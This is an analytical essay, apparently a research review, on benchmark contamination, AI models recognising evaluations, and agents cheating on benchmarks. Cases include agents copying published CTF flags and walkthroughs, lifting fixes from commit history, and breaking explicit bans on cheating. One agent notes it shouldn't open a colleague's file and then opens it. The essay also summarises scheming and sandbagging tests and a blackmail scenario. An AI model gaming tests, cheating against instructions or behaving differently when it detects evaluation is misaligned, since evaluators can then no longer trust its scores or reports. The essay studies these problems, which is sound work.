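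According to the paper, a model with broad knowledge can answer some questions it has never seen, so this result doesn't mean that MiniMax had memorised 44.5% of BrowseComp's answer key. LiveBrowseComp can't be used to separate memorised answers from broad knowledge, because it asks about recent facts, where neither helps. New questions about old facts would separate them better.

Another experiment in the paper makes it less likely that the agents were only reciting memorized answers. The researchers had agents search a fixed library from which they had removed every document that supported the correct answer. MiniMax's score fell from 44.5% to 8%, far below its score without search. An agent that firmly remembered the answers would presumably have kept to them. More than half of the agents' queries came from ideas that first appeared in their own reasoning rather than in anything they had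 retrieved, which suggests that they often guessed an answer and then looked for confirmation.

### Naming the faulty file

Researchers can test whether models remember a bug-fixing benchmark by withholding the code. Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025), in *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, gave ten models from OpenAI and Anthropic a bug report and the project's name, but not its files or a list of them, and asked which file needed changing. On SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI's o3 named a correct file 76% of the time.

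Some of this can be explained without the model remembering the benchmark. About a quarter of the reports mention the file, so Liang and colleagues also did a separate count using only reports that contained no file paths or import statements. A model that knows a popular project well can also often guess where a certain kind of bug would be, so they repeated the task on other bugs, including recent ones from the same projects and bugs from seven other popular Python projects.

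In a separate task, the models received the faulty file with the relevant functions removed and had to fill them in. Their score was the share of five-token sequences in their code that also appeared in the real, corrected functions.

| Source of the bugs | o3 names a correct file | Same, with no path in the report | Claude Opus 4's code overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 76% | 70% | 34.9% |
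| Rest of SWE-bench | 69% | 63% | 28.7% |
| Mostly newer bugs, same projects | 59% | 50% | 18.2% |
| Other popular projects | 55% | 47% | 13.9% |

Models guess the faulty file less accurately on the rest of SWE-bench than on SWE-bench Verified, which is weak evidence that they memorised the Verified tasks in particular. Experts chose those tasks partly because the reports were clear, which should make the faulty file easier to guess. The further drop in accuracy on newer bugs is more convincing, because the bugs come from the same projects and the selection of clear reports can't explain it. But models could do better on the older bugs because they remember the projects' older code and discussions, even if they never saw a copy of the benchmark.

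Liang and colleagues also gave models only the code that comes just before each change, without the bug report. Claude Opus 4 reproduced at least one changed passage word for word in 31.6% of the Verified tasks, and o3-mini did so in 11.7%. Some passages may be short enough to guess, so these figures aren't exact counts of memorised tasks.

Models can also score high on SWE-bench without relying on memory, because some bug reports include the solution. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites an earlier manual analysis of 251 repairs by an agent running GPT-4. In 32.67% of cases, the bug report contained the complete solution.

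Later studies gave models the code but disguised it. *What File-Level Hits Hide in Bug Localization* (2026) reports that changing the file paths shown to Qwen2.5-14B cut its accuracy at finding the faulty file from 62.33% to 41.97% on SWE-bench Lite, another subset. In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents could still fix the bugs in disguised code. They rewrote the bug report, renamed files and functions, reordered the code within files and rewrote some of it without changing what it did. Django's "QuerySet" might become "LedgerSuite". Their software translated the agent's commands back to the original names, so the bug and the tests stayed the same.

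With all of these changes, the share of tasks solved fell by 6.0 percentage points for DeepSeek-v4-Flash, 8.4 for GPT-5.1 and 11.2 for GPT-5.4-mini. It fell by 14.4 points for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, but the researchers tested that model only on the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of leakage. Renaming caused most of the drop, while rewording the bug report made almost no difference. The models evidently relied more on familiar names in the code than on familiar wording in the tasks. In one Django task, the agent took 217 actions instead of 37 to reach the same fix.

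Unfamiliar names might simply make code harder to understand. To check, Chen and colleagues gave GPT-5.4-mini 110 bugs from after its release. It solved 19 of them (17.27%) with the changes and the same number without them. On SWE-bench Verified, the changes reduced its successes by about a quarter, which here would be only four or five bugs. With so few bugs, the result supports the memory explanation but does not rule out some added difficulty.

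The same researchers tested for memorization more directly by revealing each bug report a little at a time while withholding the code and the fix. Human experts judged whether the model supplied correct details it had not yet received. Every model did so on more than 65% of the Verified tasks and recalled part of the actual fix or its tests on more than 18%.

### Why OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified

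OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by having experts select 500 tasks from the original benchmark. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* announced that the company had stopped reporting scores on it and advised other developers to do the same. The best published score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models' limitations.

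Engineers reviewed 138 tasks that o3 did not solve consistently and found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. Some tests required a function name that was not in the bug report, and others checked for changes that nobody had asked for. A model that remembers the original fix has an advantage on such tasks, because it can meet requirements that even a careful programmer could not have known about.

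OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task for up to 15 turns, changing its approach as it went. GPT-5 had the task's description, fix and tests, so another model checked the strongest cases to make sure GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much. All three tested models reproduced details of some tasks or their fixes.

These examples vary in how strongly they suggest memorization. GPT-5.2 received a hint that a login function should not query the database when the username is missing. The hint suggests most of the fix, but the model also supplied a second condition, about a missing password, that the hint did not mention. Gemini received only the benchmark's name and a task number, and returned the substance of the bug report and the exact line of code that fixed the bug. It had evidently memorized the task, its answer and the task number that linked them.

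As a replacement, OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro. The same questioning found fewer and milder cases of contamination there, and no model reproduced a complete fix. OpenAI later estimated that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks were broken too.

OpenAI had first suspected contamination in its own models when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that seemed almost impossible. One of them, from the web framework Django, could be solved only by adding an "edit_only" parameter, which the bug report did not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's chain of thought included the detail that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1 or 4.2. This is contamination, because part of the answer was in the training data, but the published reasoning contains no mention of SWE-bench or sign that the model recognized it.

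In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 does predict that "hidden tests" will check the new behaviour. SWE-bench uses hidden tests, so the model may have remembered how the benchmark is scored. But it could equally have learned to expect hidden tests from other coding exercises.

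## Naming the benchmark and its maker

Many coding exercises have hidden tests, so a model that expects them knows what kind of task it has, but not which benchmark the task comes from. To name the benchmark, it needs clues that are common in that benchmark and rare elsewhere. Even with good clues, models are inferring the name and sometimes get it wrong.

### The clues

Models in the 2025 study by Needham and colleagues cited formatting, synthetic web pages and flag structures as signs of a test, according to The Decoder. In a capture-the-flag (CTF) hacking exercise, a flag is a secret string that the solver has to find and submit as proof of success. Some organisers put their own name in the flag. Flags from picoCTF, a competition for students, begin with "picoCTF{", so an agent whose instructions mention this format can tell who wrote the exercise. A plain "flag{" shows only that the task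 is a CTF, which could be a test of an AI model or an exercise people do as a hobby.

The style of a question usually identifies its benchmark less precisely. The ferry question could pass for one from BrowseComp, which is far better known than GazetteQA would be, so a model that relied on style alone would probably name the wrong benchmark.

A set phrase can be strong evidence that a task is a test without identifying which test. Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro concluded that the spreadsheet task was a test because one sentence mentioned grading. The task came from GDPval, a benchmark of professional work, but neither model named GDPval in the explanations that Li and colleagues published. To name it, a model would have had to recognize the sentence as one used in GDPval tasks.

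Task identifiers are more useful for recognizing a benchmark. Gemini 3 Flash recited a bug fix when OpenAI's questioner gave it only the words "SWE-bench Verified" and a task number. A model that saw the same number in a folder name could presumably identify the benchmark from it.

An agent also sees the tools that the harness provides. UK AISI built its simulated coding sessions on Petri, Anthropic's open-source program for auditing models. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* found that, without enough guidance, the model that runs Petri's simulation invented suspiciously convenient tools and returned obviously fake results. The researchers therefore intercepted the requests that Claude Code sends to Anthropic and copied its tools from them. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 compared sessions from the two versions, it judged the one with the copied tools less test-like 74% of the time. Odd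 tools mainly show that the situation is staged, but a tool name that only one harness uses could identify that harness.

Some scenarios have become familiar. In one that Anthropic researchers published in 2025, an AI called Alex works for a company called SummitBridge. Alex learns from emails that Kyle, the chief technology officer, is having an affair and is about to wipe Alex. Researchers at Google DeepMind gave a version of this scenario to Gemini, which called it "a classic puzzle setup". Elsewhere, Gemini wrote that users who present it usually want to see whether the model will hallucinate or seek power, for example by blackmailing Kyle.

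Gemini evidently recognized the genre, but it is less clear whether it recognized this scenario. Kyle's name was in the prompt, so Gemini could repeat it without having seen the scenario before. Gemini also described other situations as a "classic" jailbreak and a "classic AI ethics test", so its use of "classic" is weak evidence that it had seen any of them before. Naming the researchers who wrote the scenario, or supplying a detail that the prompt left out, would have been much stronger evidence.

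An agent may also learn who is testing it from the machine it runs on, without remembering anything about a benchmark. When UK AISI told an agent called OpenClaw to explore its surroundings, the agent identified the institute, whose name appeared in network settings and security certificates.

### How much a clue is worth

Suppose that 1% of the tasks a model receives come from benchmark X, and that a clue appears in 50% of X's tasks and 0.1% of all others. Out of 100,000 tasks, 1,000 come from X, and 500 of those contain the clue. Of the other 99,000 tasks, 99 contain it. So about 83% of the tasks with the clue (500 of 599) come from X.

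This is an application of Bayes' theorem. The 1% is the prior, meaning the probability before we look at the clue, and the 83% is the posterior, the probability afterwards:

P(X given the clue) = (0.5 × 0.01) / (0.5 × 0.01 + 0.001 × 0.99) ≈ 0.83

The result depends heavily on how often the clue appears in tasks that are not from X:

| Share of other tasks with the clue | Probability that the task is from X |
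|---|---|
| 0.01% | 98% |
| 0.1% | 83% |
| 1% | 34% |
| 5% | 9% |
| 50% | 1% |

In the last row, the clue is as common elsewhere as it is in X, so the probability stays at 1%. By contrast, the share of X's tasks that contain the clue makes little difference. If all of them contained it instead of half, the 83% would rise only to 91%.

SWE-bench is a hard case because its tasks are real bug reports from public projects. A developer who asks a coding agent to fix a bug in Django sends it something very similar. A model that has learned to associate Django bug reports with SWE-bench will therefore often suspect the benchmark during ordinary work. UK AISI's simulated coding sessions, which most models could not tell from real ones, come close to the last row of the table. However, UK AISI examined whether models could tell that a session was a test, not whether they could identify which test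 it was.

A second clue can make up for a weak first one. A 34% probability that the task is from X means odds of about 1 to 2. If the second clue is ten times as common in X as elsewhere, the odds become 10 to 2, and the probability is back at 83%. This calculation holds only if the two clues are independent. The format of a prompt and the names of its files often come from the same template, so seeing both is then hardly better than seeing one.

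It also helps if the model already knows it is being tested. Suppose a tenth of all tests come from X. A clue that appears in 1% of other tests then gives an 85% probability that this test comes from X, compared with 34% when the model didn't know it was a test. But other tests are more likely than ordinary work to share X's clues, so the real gain may be smaller.

A model can name a benchmark without doing any of this arithmetic. The calculation shows how often a model would be right if it named X whenever it saw the clue.

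### Names that models have given

Gemini 2.5 Pro named SWE-bench and MMLU in the 2025 study. This shows that a model can identify a benchmark from a transcript, but The Decoder's account includes no figures for how often this happened or how often the name was wrong. The researchers had also asked whether each transcript came from a test, and the question itself sometimes tipped the model off. SWE-bench and MMLU are also two of the best-known benchmarks, and a model that called every multiple-choice question MMLU would often be right.

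METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, reported in 2025 that OpenAI's GPT-5 in some cases acknowledged that it was being tested and sometimes identified the specific evaluation. In other cases, GPT-5 was right about being tested but named the wrong evaluator, such as Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

OpenAI quotes this observation in a 2026 post on metagaming and suggests that GPT-5 may not have been mistaken about the evaluator, since the model seems to use "Redwood" for almost anything to do with AI safety or evaluation. In the five tests the post examines, "Redwood" appeared in the model's reasoning more often than "OpenAI". The word sometimes came up while the model was thinking about similar tasks that it supposedly knew but may have made up.

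If that is right, a sentence like "this is a Redwood test" may mean little more than "this is a safety test". Researchers who treat it as a guess about who made the test would record a mistake whenever the test came from elsewhere, even though the model made no claim about the maker. If GPT-5 used "Redwood" just as loosely for a test that Redwood Research had written, it would appear to have identified the maker, but the match would be a coincidence.

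Evidence for newer models is not always more specific. METR (2026) observed "substantial situational awareness and reasoning about the evaluation environment" in GPT-5.6 Sol but gave no example of the model naming a benchmark.

### Recognising the kind of test but not its purpose

Models often recognise what kind of test they are taking without naming it. Apollo Research's *Claude Sonnet 3.7 (often) knows when it's in alignment evaluations* (2025) covers five tests of scheming, which means pursuing goals without the developers' knowledge. In each test, the model works at a command line and finds files that reveal a conflict between its goal and what its users or developers want. A second model then searched the first model's reasoning for remarks about being tested and had to quote them exactly, which made its verdicts easier to check.

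The highest rate, 33%, came from one version of a sandbagging test. Claude received ten multiple-choice questions and was free to look around. It then found a document in which the developers said they hoped for a low score and would remove some of its abilities if it scored high. Because the prompt described the questions as an evaluation, only remarks about a second, undeclared test counted. When Claude made such remarks, it correctly identified that the test was meant to show whether it would report its abilities honestly or protect its goal.

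Claude did worse on the other four tests, which give the model a chance to disable monitoring, copy itself to another server, rewrite its future instructions or manipulate a ranking of emails. It often realised the situation was artificial, but took the developers' memo for a test of whether it would stick to its assigned goal, or for an attempt to manipulate it. Apollo Research found no transcript in which Claude's reasoning described the subversive act that the test was designed to detect.

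Claude almost always recognised these transcripts as alignment tests when the researchers showed them to it afterwards and asked, without mentioning evaluations, for its one-sentence best guess at why the interaction had taken place. GPT-4.5 consistently took the sandbagging transcripts for a plain test of ability, which is what the instructions in them claimed. The answers also depended on trivial details, such as the transcript's data format. GPT-4.5 was less likely to see an alignment test when the transcript was in JSON than when it was in XML, while the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet was more likely to.

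Google DeepMind's researchers found that Gemini 3.1 Pro can also recognize that a scenario is artificial but misread its purpose. They ran it in three environments, one of them a suite of 40 workplace scenarios in which doing the task conflicts with ethics. In one scenario, an AI must complete a clinic's patient records before an audit, although some of the data does not exist. A judge model read Gemini's full reasoning and recorded how Gemini interpreted the situation. When Gemini clearly treated the situation as contrived, it mostly took it for a safety test or a puzzle with a hidden trick, and it often called the puzzle a CTF.

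The puzzle reading was wrong because the scenarios were designed to test conduct. Gemini sometimes described a scenario as both a test and a puzzle. In one run it wrote that the scenario was a classic ethics test, raised the possibility of a trap, and then called it an "incredibly clever puzzle". A researcher who looked only for the word "test" would have counted this run as a correct identification.

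### o3 and the "autop grader"

OpenAI's o3 produced the name that looks most like inside knowledge. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen et al., 2025) has an appendix of passages in which o3 reasons about the harness it believes is running the test, and some of them mention an "OpenAI autop grader". This sounds like a particular program, and people outside OpenAI wondered where o3 got the name.

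Text about the grader may have leaked into o3's training data. In that case o3 should have learned something about it, such as what it checks. A reader who questioned the released model about "autop" got very little information, but this is weak evidence against a leak, since a model can learn more than it reproduces when asked.

Alternatively, o3 may have picked up the word "autop" during reinforcement learning. In this stage of training, a model attempts many tasks, and the training strengthens whatever led to high scores. Automatic graders score much of this work, so a model could come to use a word for them without having read about any particular one. "Autop" was almost absent from o3's reasoning at the start of this stage and became much more common. "Watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" followed the same pattern, and increasingly referred to something outside the scenario that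 was overseeing or scoring the model.

o3 also uses "autop" loosely. In one passage, "autop-run" seems to mean a test harness. One of the researchers therefore leaned towards reading it as shorthand for anything connected with the harness, and guessed that it derives from AutoPrompt, the title of a 2020 paper on generating prompts automatically.

The shorthand explanation seems more likely to me, mostly because of this loose usage. The increase during training is less informative, because o3 could have read the word earlier and started using it only when thinking about graders became useful. The two explanations also overlap, because some training tasks may have included a grading script that contained the word. A version of o3 from late in this training referred to scoring scripts in "tasks previously solved". The paper's anti-scheming training can't be the source, since the examples come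 from the ordinary o3, which did not go through it.

OpenAI could find out more by searching the original training text and the files in the training tasks for "autop". If the word appears in neither, o3 presumably made it up. The word would then be evidence that o3 expects a grader, but not that it knows whose grader it is. The late version of o3 also searched its files for "grade" and "Grader", which it could do without knowing whose grader to expect.

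### Separating recognition from a lucky guess

Researchers can check whether a model names the right benchmark, but its score depends on which benchmarks they include. If 60 of 100 web research questions come from BrowseComp, a model that always answers "BrowseComp" is right 60% of the time. Researchers would need a mix of well-known and obscure benchmarks to detect this kind of guessing.

Questions that only look like the benchmark are more informative. Suppose researchers ask three models where each question comes from, without suggesting that it is a test. They use published GazetteQA questions, new ones that the library group has kept private, questions that another group wrote in the same style, and real requests from local historians. These invented results show how often each model answers "GazetteQA":

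| Questions | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published GazetteQA | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Unpublished GazetteQA | 75% | 10% | 75% |
| Another group's imitations | 70% | 5% | 10% |
| Real requests | 20% | 1% | 1% |

All three models do equally well on the published questions. Model A has learned to associate the benchmark's name with a style, so it is wrong about most imitations and a fifth of real requests. Model B rarely names the benchmark when given questions it cannot have seen, which suggests that it has memorized particular items. Only Model C can identify GazetteQA from a feature that new questions share with the published ones but imitations lack.

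The last row of the table matters because models see far more real work than test questions. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) makes a similar comparison, but for awareness of testing in general. The method trains one copy of a model to describe activations in words and another to reconstruct the activations from the description, and it judges the description by how accurate the reconstruction is. In these descriptions, Claude showed signs of believing it was in a test on 26% of SWE-bench Verified problems and in under 1% of real Claude.ai conversations from users who had agreed to their use for training.

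That apparently low rate of false alarms comes from Claude.ai, a general chat service where most conversations presumably look nothing like a bug report from a Python project. Real requests to fix such bugs would be a harder comparison. The descriptions also can't establish which benchmark a model has identified, because they sometimes contain invented details. One wrongly attributed a phrase about a white jacket to the prompt. A benchmark's name could be invented in the same way. Anthropic looks for recurring themes and tries to confirm them by other methods.

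OpenAI has looked for metagaming in real use by reading what models write. After checking the flagged cases, human reviewers confirmed it in about 0.01% of a sample of internal conversations with Codex, its coding agent, and about 0.03% of a sample of ChatGPT replies. These figures cover any reasoning about grading or oversight, including cases where no benchmark came up, but leave out whatever the models did not write down. A false-alarm rate from written remarks is therefore comparable only with a recognition rate measured the same way.

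Asking the same question repeatedly helps rule out chance. A model that picked at random among five plausible names would give the same name ten times in a row about once in two million attempts. But a model could also give the same wrong answer every time out of habit, as GPT-5 may have done with "Redwood". Changing a transcript from XML to JSON can also change how a model judges it, so researchers should vary the format between runs as well as repeat the question.

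Researchers can also change one clue at a time. If a model stops naming SWE-bench after they remove the task number from a folder name, it probably recognized the benchmark from that number. This is more reliable than asking the model how it recognized the benchmark, because it may cite the formatting when it relied on the number.

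## Finding answers during the test, and how often it happens

An agent that can search the web doesn't need to remember a benchmark's answers, because it can find them during the test. Finding them this way is search-time contamination, whatever the agent was looking for. But how much we can conclude about what the agent knew depends on what it meant to find.

Sometimes an agent finds the answer by accident. Wang and colleagues describe a run in which Tongyi Deep Research, an open research agent from Alibaba, was working on a question from MedQA, a medical exam benchmark. The agent opened a page on the study-help site Chegg that contained the answer, abandoned its own reasoning and adopted that answer. It could have done this without detecting that it was taking a test.

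Other agents search for a published solution. The benchmark Cybench consists of 40 challenges from past hacking contests, and competitors in such contests often publish walkthroughs afterwards. NIST's AI testing centre, CAISI, found that GPT-5 had downloaded a walkthrough, searched it for text formatted like a flag and submitted what it found. To do this, a model has to suspect that somebody has already solved the challenge, but it doesn't have to know that the challenge is part of Cybench.

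The most deliberate agents look for the benchmark itself, as Claude Opus 4.6 did on BrowseComp. *CTFusion* (Lee, Bae and Yun, 2026) reports a case from NYU CTF Bench, another collection of past hacking challenges. Their agent opened the benchmark's documentation, installed the software package its makers distribute, and read the flag from it. The package contained the flags for every challenge.

### How much a leaked answer helps

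Wang and colleagues distinguish three grades of exposure. In benchmark metadata leakage, a search result's address points to a benchmark or a site that hosts test questions. In question-context leakage, a page contains the question or its source. In explicit answer leakage, the page also contains the answer.

In one study, researchers ran the agent Tongyi Deep Research on six sets of medical questions and had a language model judge whether the pages the agent opened gave away the answer. They compared the judge with human labels on Medbullets, where it found 83.3% of the leaks and had no false positives.

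| Benchmark | Questions | Agent found the answer | Accuracy on those | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA | 2,089 | 24.3% | 94.9% | 87.3% |
| MMLU (medical) | 544 | 7.7% | 97.6% | 94.9% |
| Medbullets | 298 | 3.0% | 88.9% | 76.2% |
| MedQA | 1,273 | 2.7% | 97.1% | 91.3% |
| HLE (medical) | 149 | 2.0% | 100% | 24.8% |
| MedXpertQA | 2,450 | 0.9% | 73.9% | 40.6% |

Only explicit answers helped consistently. On MedMCQA, the agent's answer was right in 19% of cases just before it found the published answer and in 79% just after. Some websites listed the options in a different order, and the agent sometimes took another turn or two to notice. If the leaked questions were no easier than the rest, the leaks added about 2.5 percentage points to the agent's MedMCQA score.

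The paper reports score inflation of up to 4% on questions from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a very difficult benchmark. This appears to be the difference between the agent's score on all 149 questions (24.8%) and its score on those where no search returned a suspicious address (20.8%). I doubt that contamination explains all of it. The agent found the answers to only three questions, which could have added at most two percentage points, and the two groups of questions may differ in difficulty.

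The agent was often less accurate on questions whose text it found without the answer, getting 61.7% of them right on MedMCQA. Hard questions probably take more searches, which gives the agent more chances to come across their text. But an agent that has found the question may soon find the answer too. On the four benchmarks with a clear effect, the agent was 2.5 to 6.7 times as likely to find the answer on a given turn if it had already seen the question.

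A model can often find answers during a test without scoring much higher as a result. On the first 100 MedQA questions, Google's Gemini Deep Research visited a page with both the question and the answer 60 times. It scored 99% with web search and 97% without, so it could have answered almost all of them without searching. A research agent from the company Valyu had no such leaks on MedQA, perhaps because it seems to search curated sources such as PubMed, a database of medical papers. But on PubMedQA, a benchmark built from PubMed articles, the Valyu agent's leakage rate was 78%.

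Researchers at the data company Scale AI studied search-time contamination in 2025 and found that agents located the correct answers online for about 3% of benchmark questions, according to *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues, 2026). They looked for addresses on Hugging Face, so they would have missed copies on forums and exam sites. Even so, 3% is close to what Wang and colleagues found on all their benchmarks except MedMCQA, whose questions come from Indian entrance exams that many websites reproduce.

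### Tasks that give away their source

Benchmark makers often build tasks from public material, and a task may contain a detail that can be used to find that material. Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, describe an example from SWE-bench Pro, the benchmark that OpenAI recommended as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified. The task was to let Open Library, an online book catalogue, import records from the ISBNdb database. The benchmark's makers had built the task from a commit, a saved change in a project's version history, and the task identifier included the commit's identifying code. Anyone who saw the identifier could look up the change that solved the task.

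The agent, which ran Claude Opus 4.8, downloaded the public project, found the change in its history and copied the solution. It passed without working out how to add the feature.

The agent may not have needed the identifier. Shao and colleagues report that it searched the project's history for the change. The change's description mentions importing from ISBNdb, and the task presumably did too. Removing the code from the identifier would remove the most direct clue but still leave the project's name and the subject of the change. The agent inferred where the answer was, but it may not have recognised SWE-bench Pro, since any programmer who wanted to copy the change would look in the same place.

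A task's labels can also reveal its source. In one of Lee and colleagues' runs on NYU CTF Bench, the challenge's category was "NYU-2023-Quals", which gives the university's initials, the year and the round of the contest.

Some tasks are so specific that a model can find their source even when nothing labels the test. FrontierScience, a benchmark from OpenAI, includes research problems whose solutions are in published papers. Shao and colleagues audited 494 passing runs by GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.6, an open Chinese model, and judged that 67% of the scores overstated the agent's ability. In most of these runs, the agent had found the paper and copied from it.

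### Why audits of hacking benchmarks disagree

Three audits of Cybench give very different impressions of how often agents cheat.

NIST's figure of 0.3% comes from four successful cases, three by GPT-5 and one by OpenAI's o3. The Meerkat study, which Adam Stein, Davis Brown and colleagues published in April 2026, found 16 cases among 464 successful runs, or 3.4%, according to Kouremetis and colleagues at the security company Dreadnode. The Dreadnode team also tested 22 models on Cybench's 23 medium-difficulty challenges and found cheating in 78 of 210 passes, or 37.1%. All but one of the models cheated at least once.

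| Audit | What it counted | Divided by | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST | Passes with a flag or walkthrough found online | All runs | 0.3% |
| Meerkat | Passes that used a public write-up or overwrote tests | Successful runs | 3.4% |
| Kouremetis and colleagues | Passes with any sign of cheating | Successful runs | 37.1% |

NIST calculated its cheating rate as a share of all runs, including those where the agent failed. On that basis, Dreadnode's rate would be 15.4% (78 cheated passes in 506 runs), still about 50 times NIST's. Dreadnode and the Meerkat study both divided by successful runs, so none of the elevenfold difference between their rates comes from the denominator.

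The definition of cheating matters more. Kouremetis and colleagues counted a web search as cheating if the query named the challenge or the contest, whether or not the agent found a solution. They also counted attempts to find the flag on the agent's own machine. Under this definition, a pass would count as cheating even if the agent searched for a walkthrough, found nothing useful and then solved the challenge by itself. NIST and Meerkat counted only cases where the shortcut worked. NIST calls its figure a lower bound, and CAISI reports that unsuccessful attempts were much more common. For example, every model tried to guess a flag at least once, but none succeeded.

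Dreadnode's agents could call a web search tool directly, while CAISI's had to reach the internet through a command line or a program they wrote. Many of CAISI's models were also older, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Kouremetis and colleagues suggest that other evaluators' instructions may already have discouraged cheating. This can't explain NIST's low figure, because NIST's AI centre, CAISI, says in *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* that it had not told models they couldn't look up flags or walkthroughs on Cybench.

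UK AISI's audit used different challenges and a broad definition of cheating. It counted any action that was out of scope or against the rules and that the agent took as a shortcut, CyberScoop reports. All five models tested tried to cheat, and the rate for GPT-5.4 was about 14%, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*.

On NYU CTF Bench, Lee and colleagues compared an existing hacking agent with a version that could search the web. The original solved 12.59% of problems and the version with search solved 24.07%. They found 71 cheating attempts in the logs of the version with search. The agent copied a flag in 63 of them and used a published write-up in the other eight.

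The percentages correspond to about 130 successes with search and 68 without, across three models and 180 problems. If nearly all of the 71 attempts worked, they could therefore explain the extra 62 successes. Some of the improvement may have come from legitimate research, because the agent also used the web to read about general techniques. The researchers had it begin every challenge with a web search, as they say human competitors do, so the 71 attempts don't show how often an agent would look for answers unprompted.

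### Telling agents not to cheat

Kouremetis and colleagues also tested whether instructions could reduce cheating. Each model attempted each challenge once with no mention of cheating, once with a plain ban and once with a stricter one. In the plain ban, they told the model to exploit the actual vulnerability and not to look for the flag or solution online or in the test's files. In the stricter ban, they listed prohibited actions and warned that the evaluation was monitored and that taking any of those actions would mean failure.

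| Instructions | Runs with attempted cheating | Passes with cheating | Share of runs passed without cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ban | 33.0% | 78 of 210 | 26.1% |
| Plain ban | 18.6% | 30 of 204 | 36.0% |
| Stricter ban | 8.5% | 11 of 185 | 34.4% |

The stricter ban reduced attempts by about three quarters, but eight models still passed at least one challenge by cheating. Web searches for solutions became much rarer, while attempts to find the flag on the machine did not. Seven models that had never tried this without a ban did so under the stricter one. In seven cases, a model mentioned the ban in its reasoning and then broke it. The stricter ban combined a list of rules with a threat and a reminder of monitoring, so we can't tell which of these reduced the attempts.

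Without a ban, models passed 41.5% of runs, but only 26.1% without any sign of cheating. Kouremetis and colleagues treat the 15-point difference as inflation. But judging by the results under the plain ban (last column), Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4 could evidently solve many of the challenges on which they had cheated. Claude Opus 4.8 cheated in 11 of its 19 passes without a ban, but passed 20 challenges under the plain ban and cheated in none of them. GPT-5.4 went from two clean passes to nine.

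I therefore think 26.1% is too low an estimate of what the models can do honestly. The 36.0% from the plain ban is a better estimate, and would put the inflation at five or six points. Each model attempted each challenge only once per set of instructions, and Kouremetis and colleagues estimate that two runs of the same model can differ by about four of the 23 challenges by chance. The figures for single models are therefore uncertain, but the average over 21 or 22 models should be steadier.

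Lee and colleagues told their agent that had no web search to rely only on its own reasoning and not on pre-trained knowledge. Its successes fell from 49 to 35 out of 360. They attribute the difference to remembered solutions. It could also be chance, or the instruction may have discouraged the agent from using ordinary knowledge of hacking.

### When a pass is unearned

If nobody has told an agent not to search for a solution, it is debatable whether searching is cheating. A programmer fixing a bug at work would be foolish not to check whether somebody has already fixed it.

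*CHEATBENCH* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) deals with this by requiring a clear expectation of honest work. The instructions don't have to list every forbidden action, as long as common sense makes the expectation clear. A candidate in a job interview, for example, knows not to hand in someone else's work. An agent may consult an existing proof if the user simply wants a proof, but not if the user is assessing the agent's ability to prove things.

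The same requirement makes the definition of an unearned pass more precise. A pass is unearned if the scorer accepts it although the agent did not do the work that the task clearly called for. If GazetteQA's instructions ask the agent to work out the ferry answer from old newspapers, a pass is unearned when the agent copies "1911" from a forum, even one it found by accident. If the instructions ask only for the right year from any source, the same pass is earned, although the benchmark may not have measured what its makers wanted.

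An agent can get an unearned pass without cheating. In one run that Shao and colleagues examined, an agent read a book chapter it was supposed to summarise and stopped without writing anything, but the scorer still gave it full marks.

CheatBench measures attempts to cheat, including those that fail. Each task comes with a planted clue to a shortcut. In one, the agent has to work out a photograph's location from what the picture shows, and the image file mentions another file that contains the coordinates. The agent is allowed to notice this, but trying to read the second file counts as cheating.

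Phan and colleagues tested nine agents on ten categories of task. Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest average cheating rate, 11.2%, and Grok 4.7 had the highest, 77.9%. One category measures how far an agent shifts its forecasts towards the user's views, so its score is not a share of runs. We can't infer from these figures how often agents cheat on other benchmarks, where shortcuts may be harder to find. The figures also depend on the harness. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 cheated in 41.6% of cases with Meta's harness and 96.6% with a general one.

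Small changes to the instructions also affect how often agents cheat. In a chess task, cheating fell sharply when Phan and colleagues asked agents to demonstrate their ability against other players, instead of asking them to beat the best chess algorithms as an earlier prompt had. Adding "Don't cheat!" or asking for the agent's own work often reduced cheating too, but asking for its own work raised the rate for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

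Some agents understand that they shouldn't look at existing answers but do it anyway. Claude Opus 5 had to design a protein so that a manager could assess its skills. After seven rejected designs, it found a colleague's submission, wrote that using the submission would misrepresent its abilities and that it shouldn't look, and opened the file in its next action.

### Finding unearned passes in transcripts

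A scorer usually checks only the result, so auditors have to read the transcript to find out how the agent reached it. Transcripts are long (Dreadnode's averaged about 111 messages per run), so language models do most of the reading.

In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) audited 3,810 passing runs from five benchmarks. A program first searched each transcript for warning signs, such as visits to outside websites or use of a project's version history. If the agent had looked at the history, the program also compared what the agent saw with what it submitted. A language model then read the transcript and classified the pass as legitimate unless there was evidence against it.

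A second model argues against the first model's decision. It looks for evidence of cheating if the first model accepted the pass, and tests whether the evidence is sound if the first model rejected it. A third model settles disagreements. These extra checks changed the outcome in 7.9% of cases.

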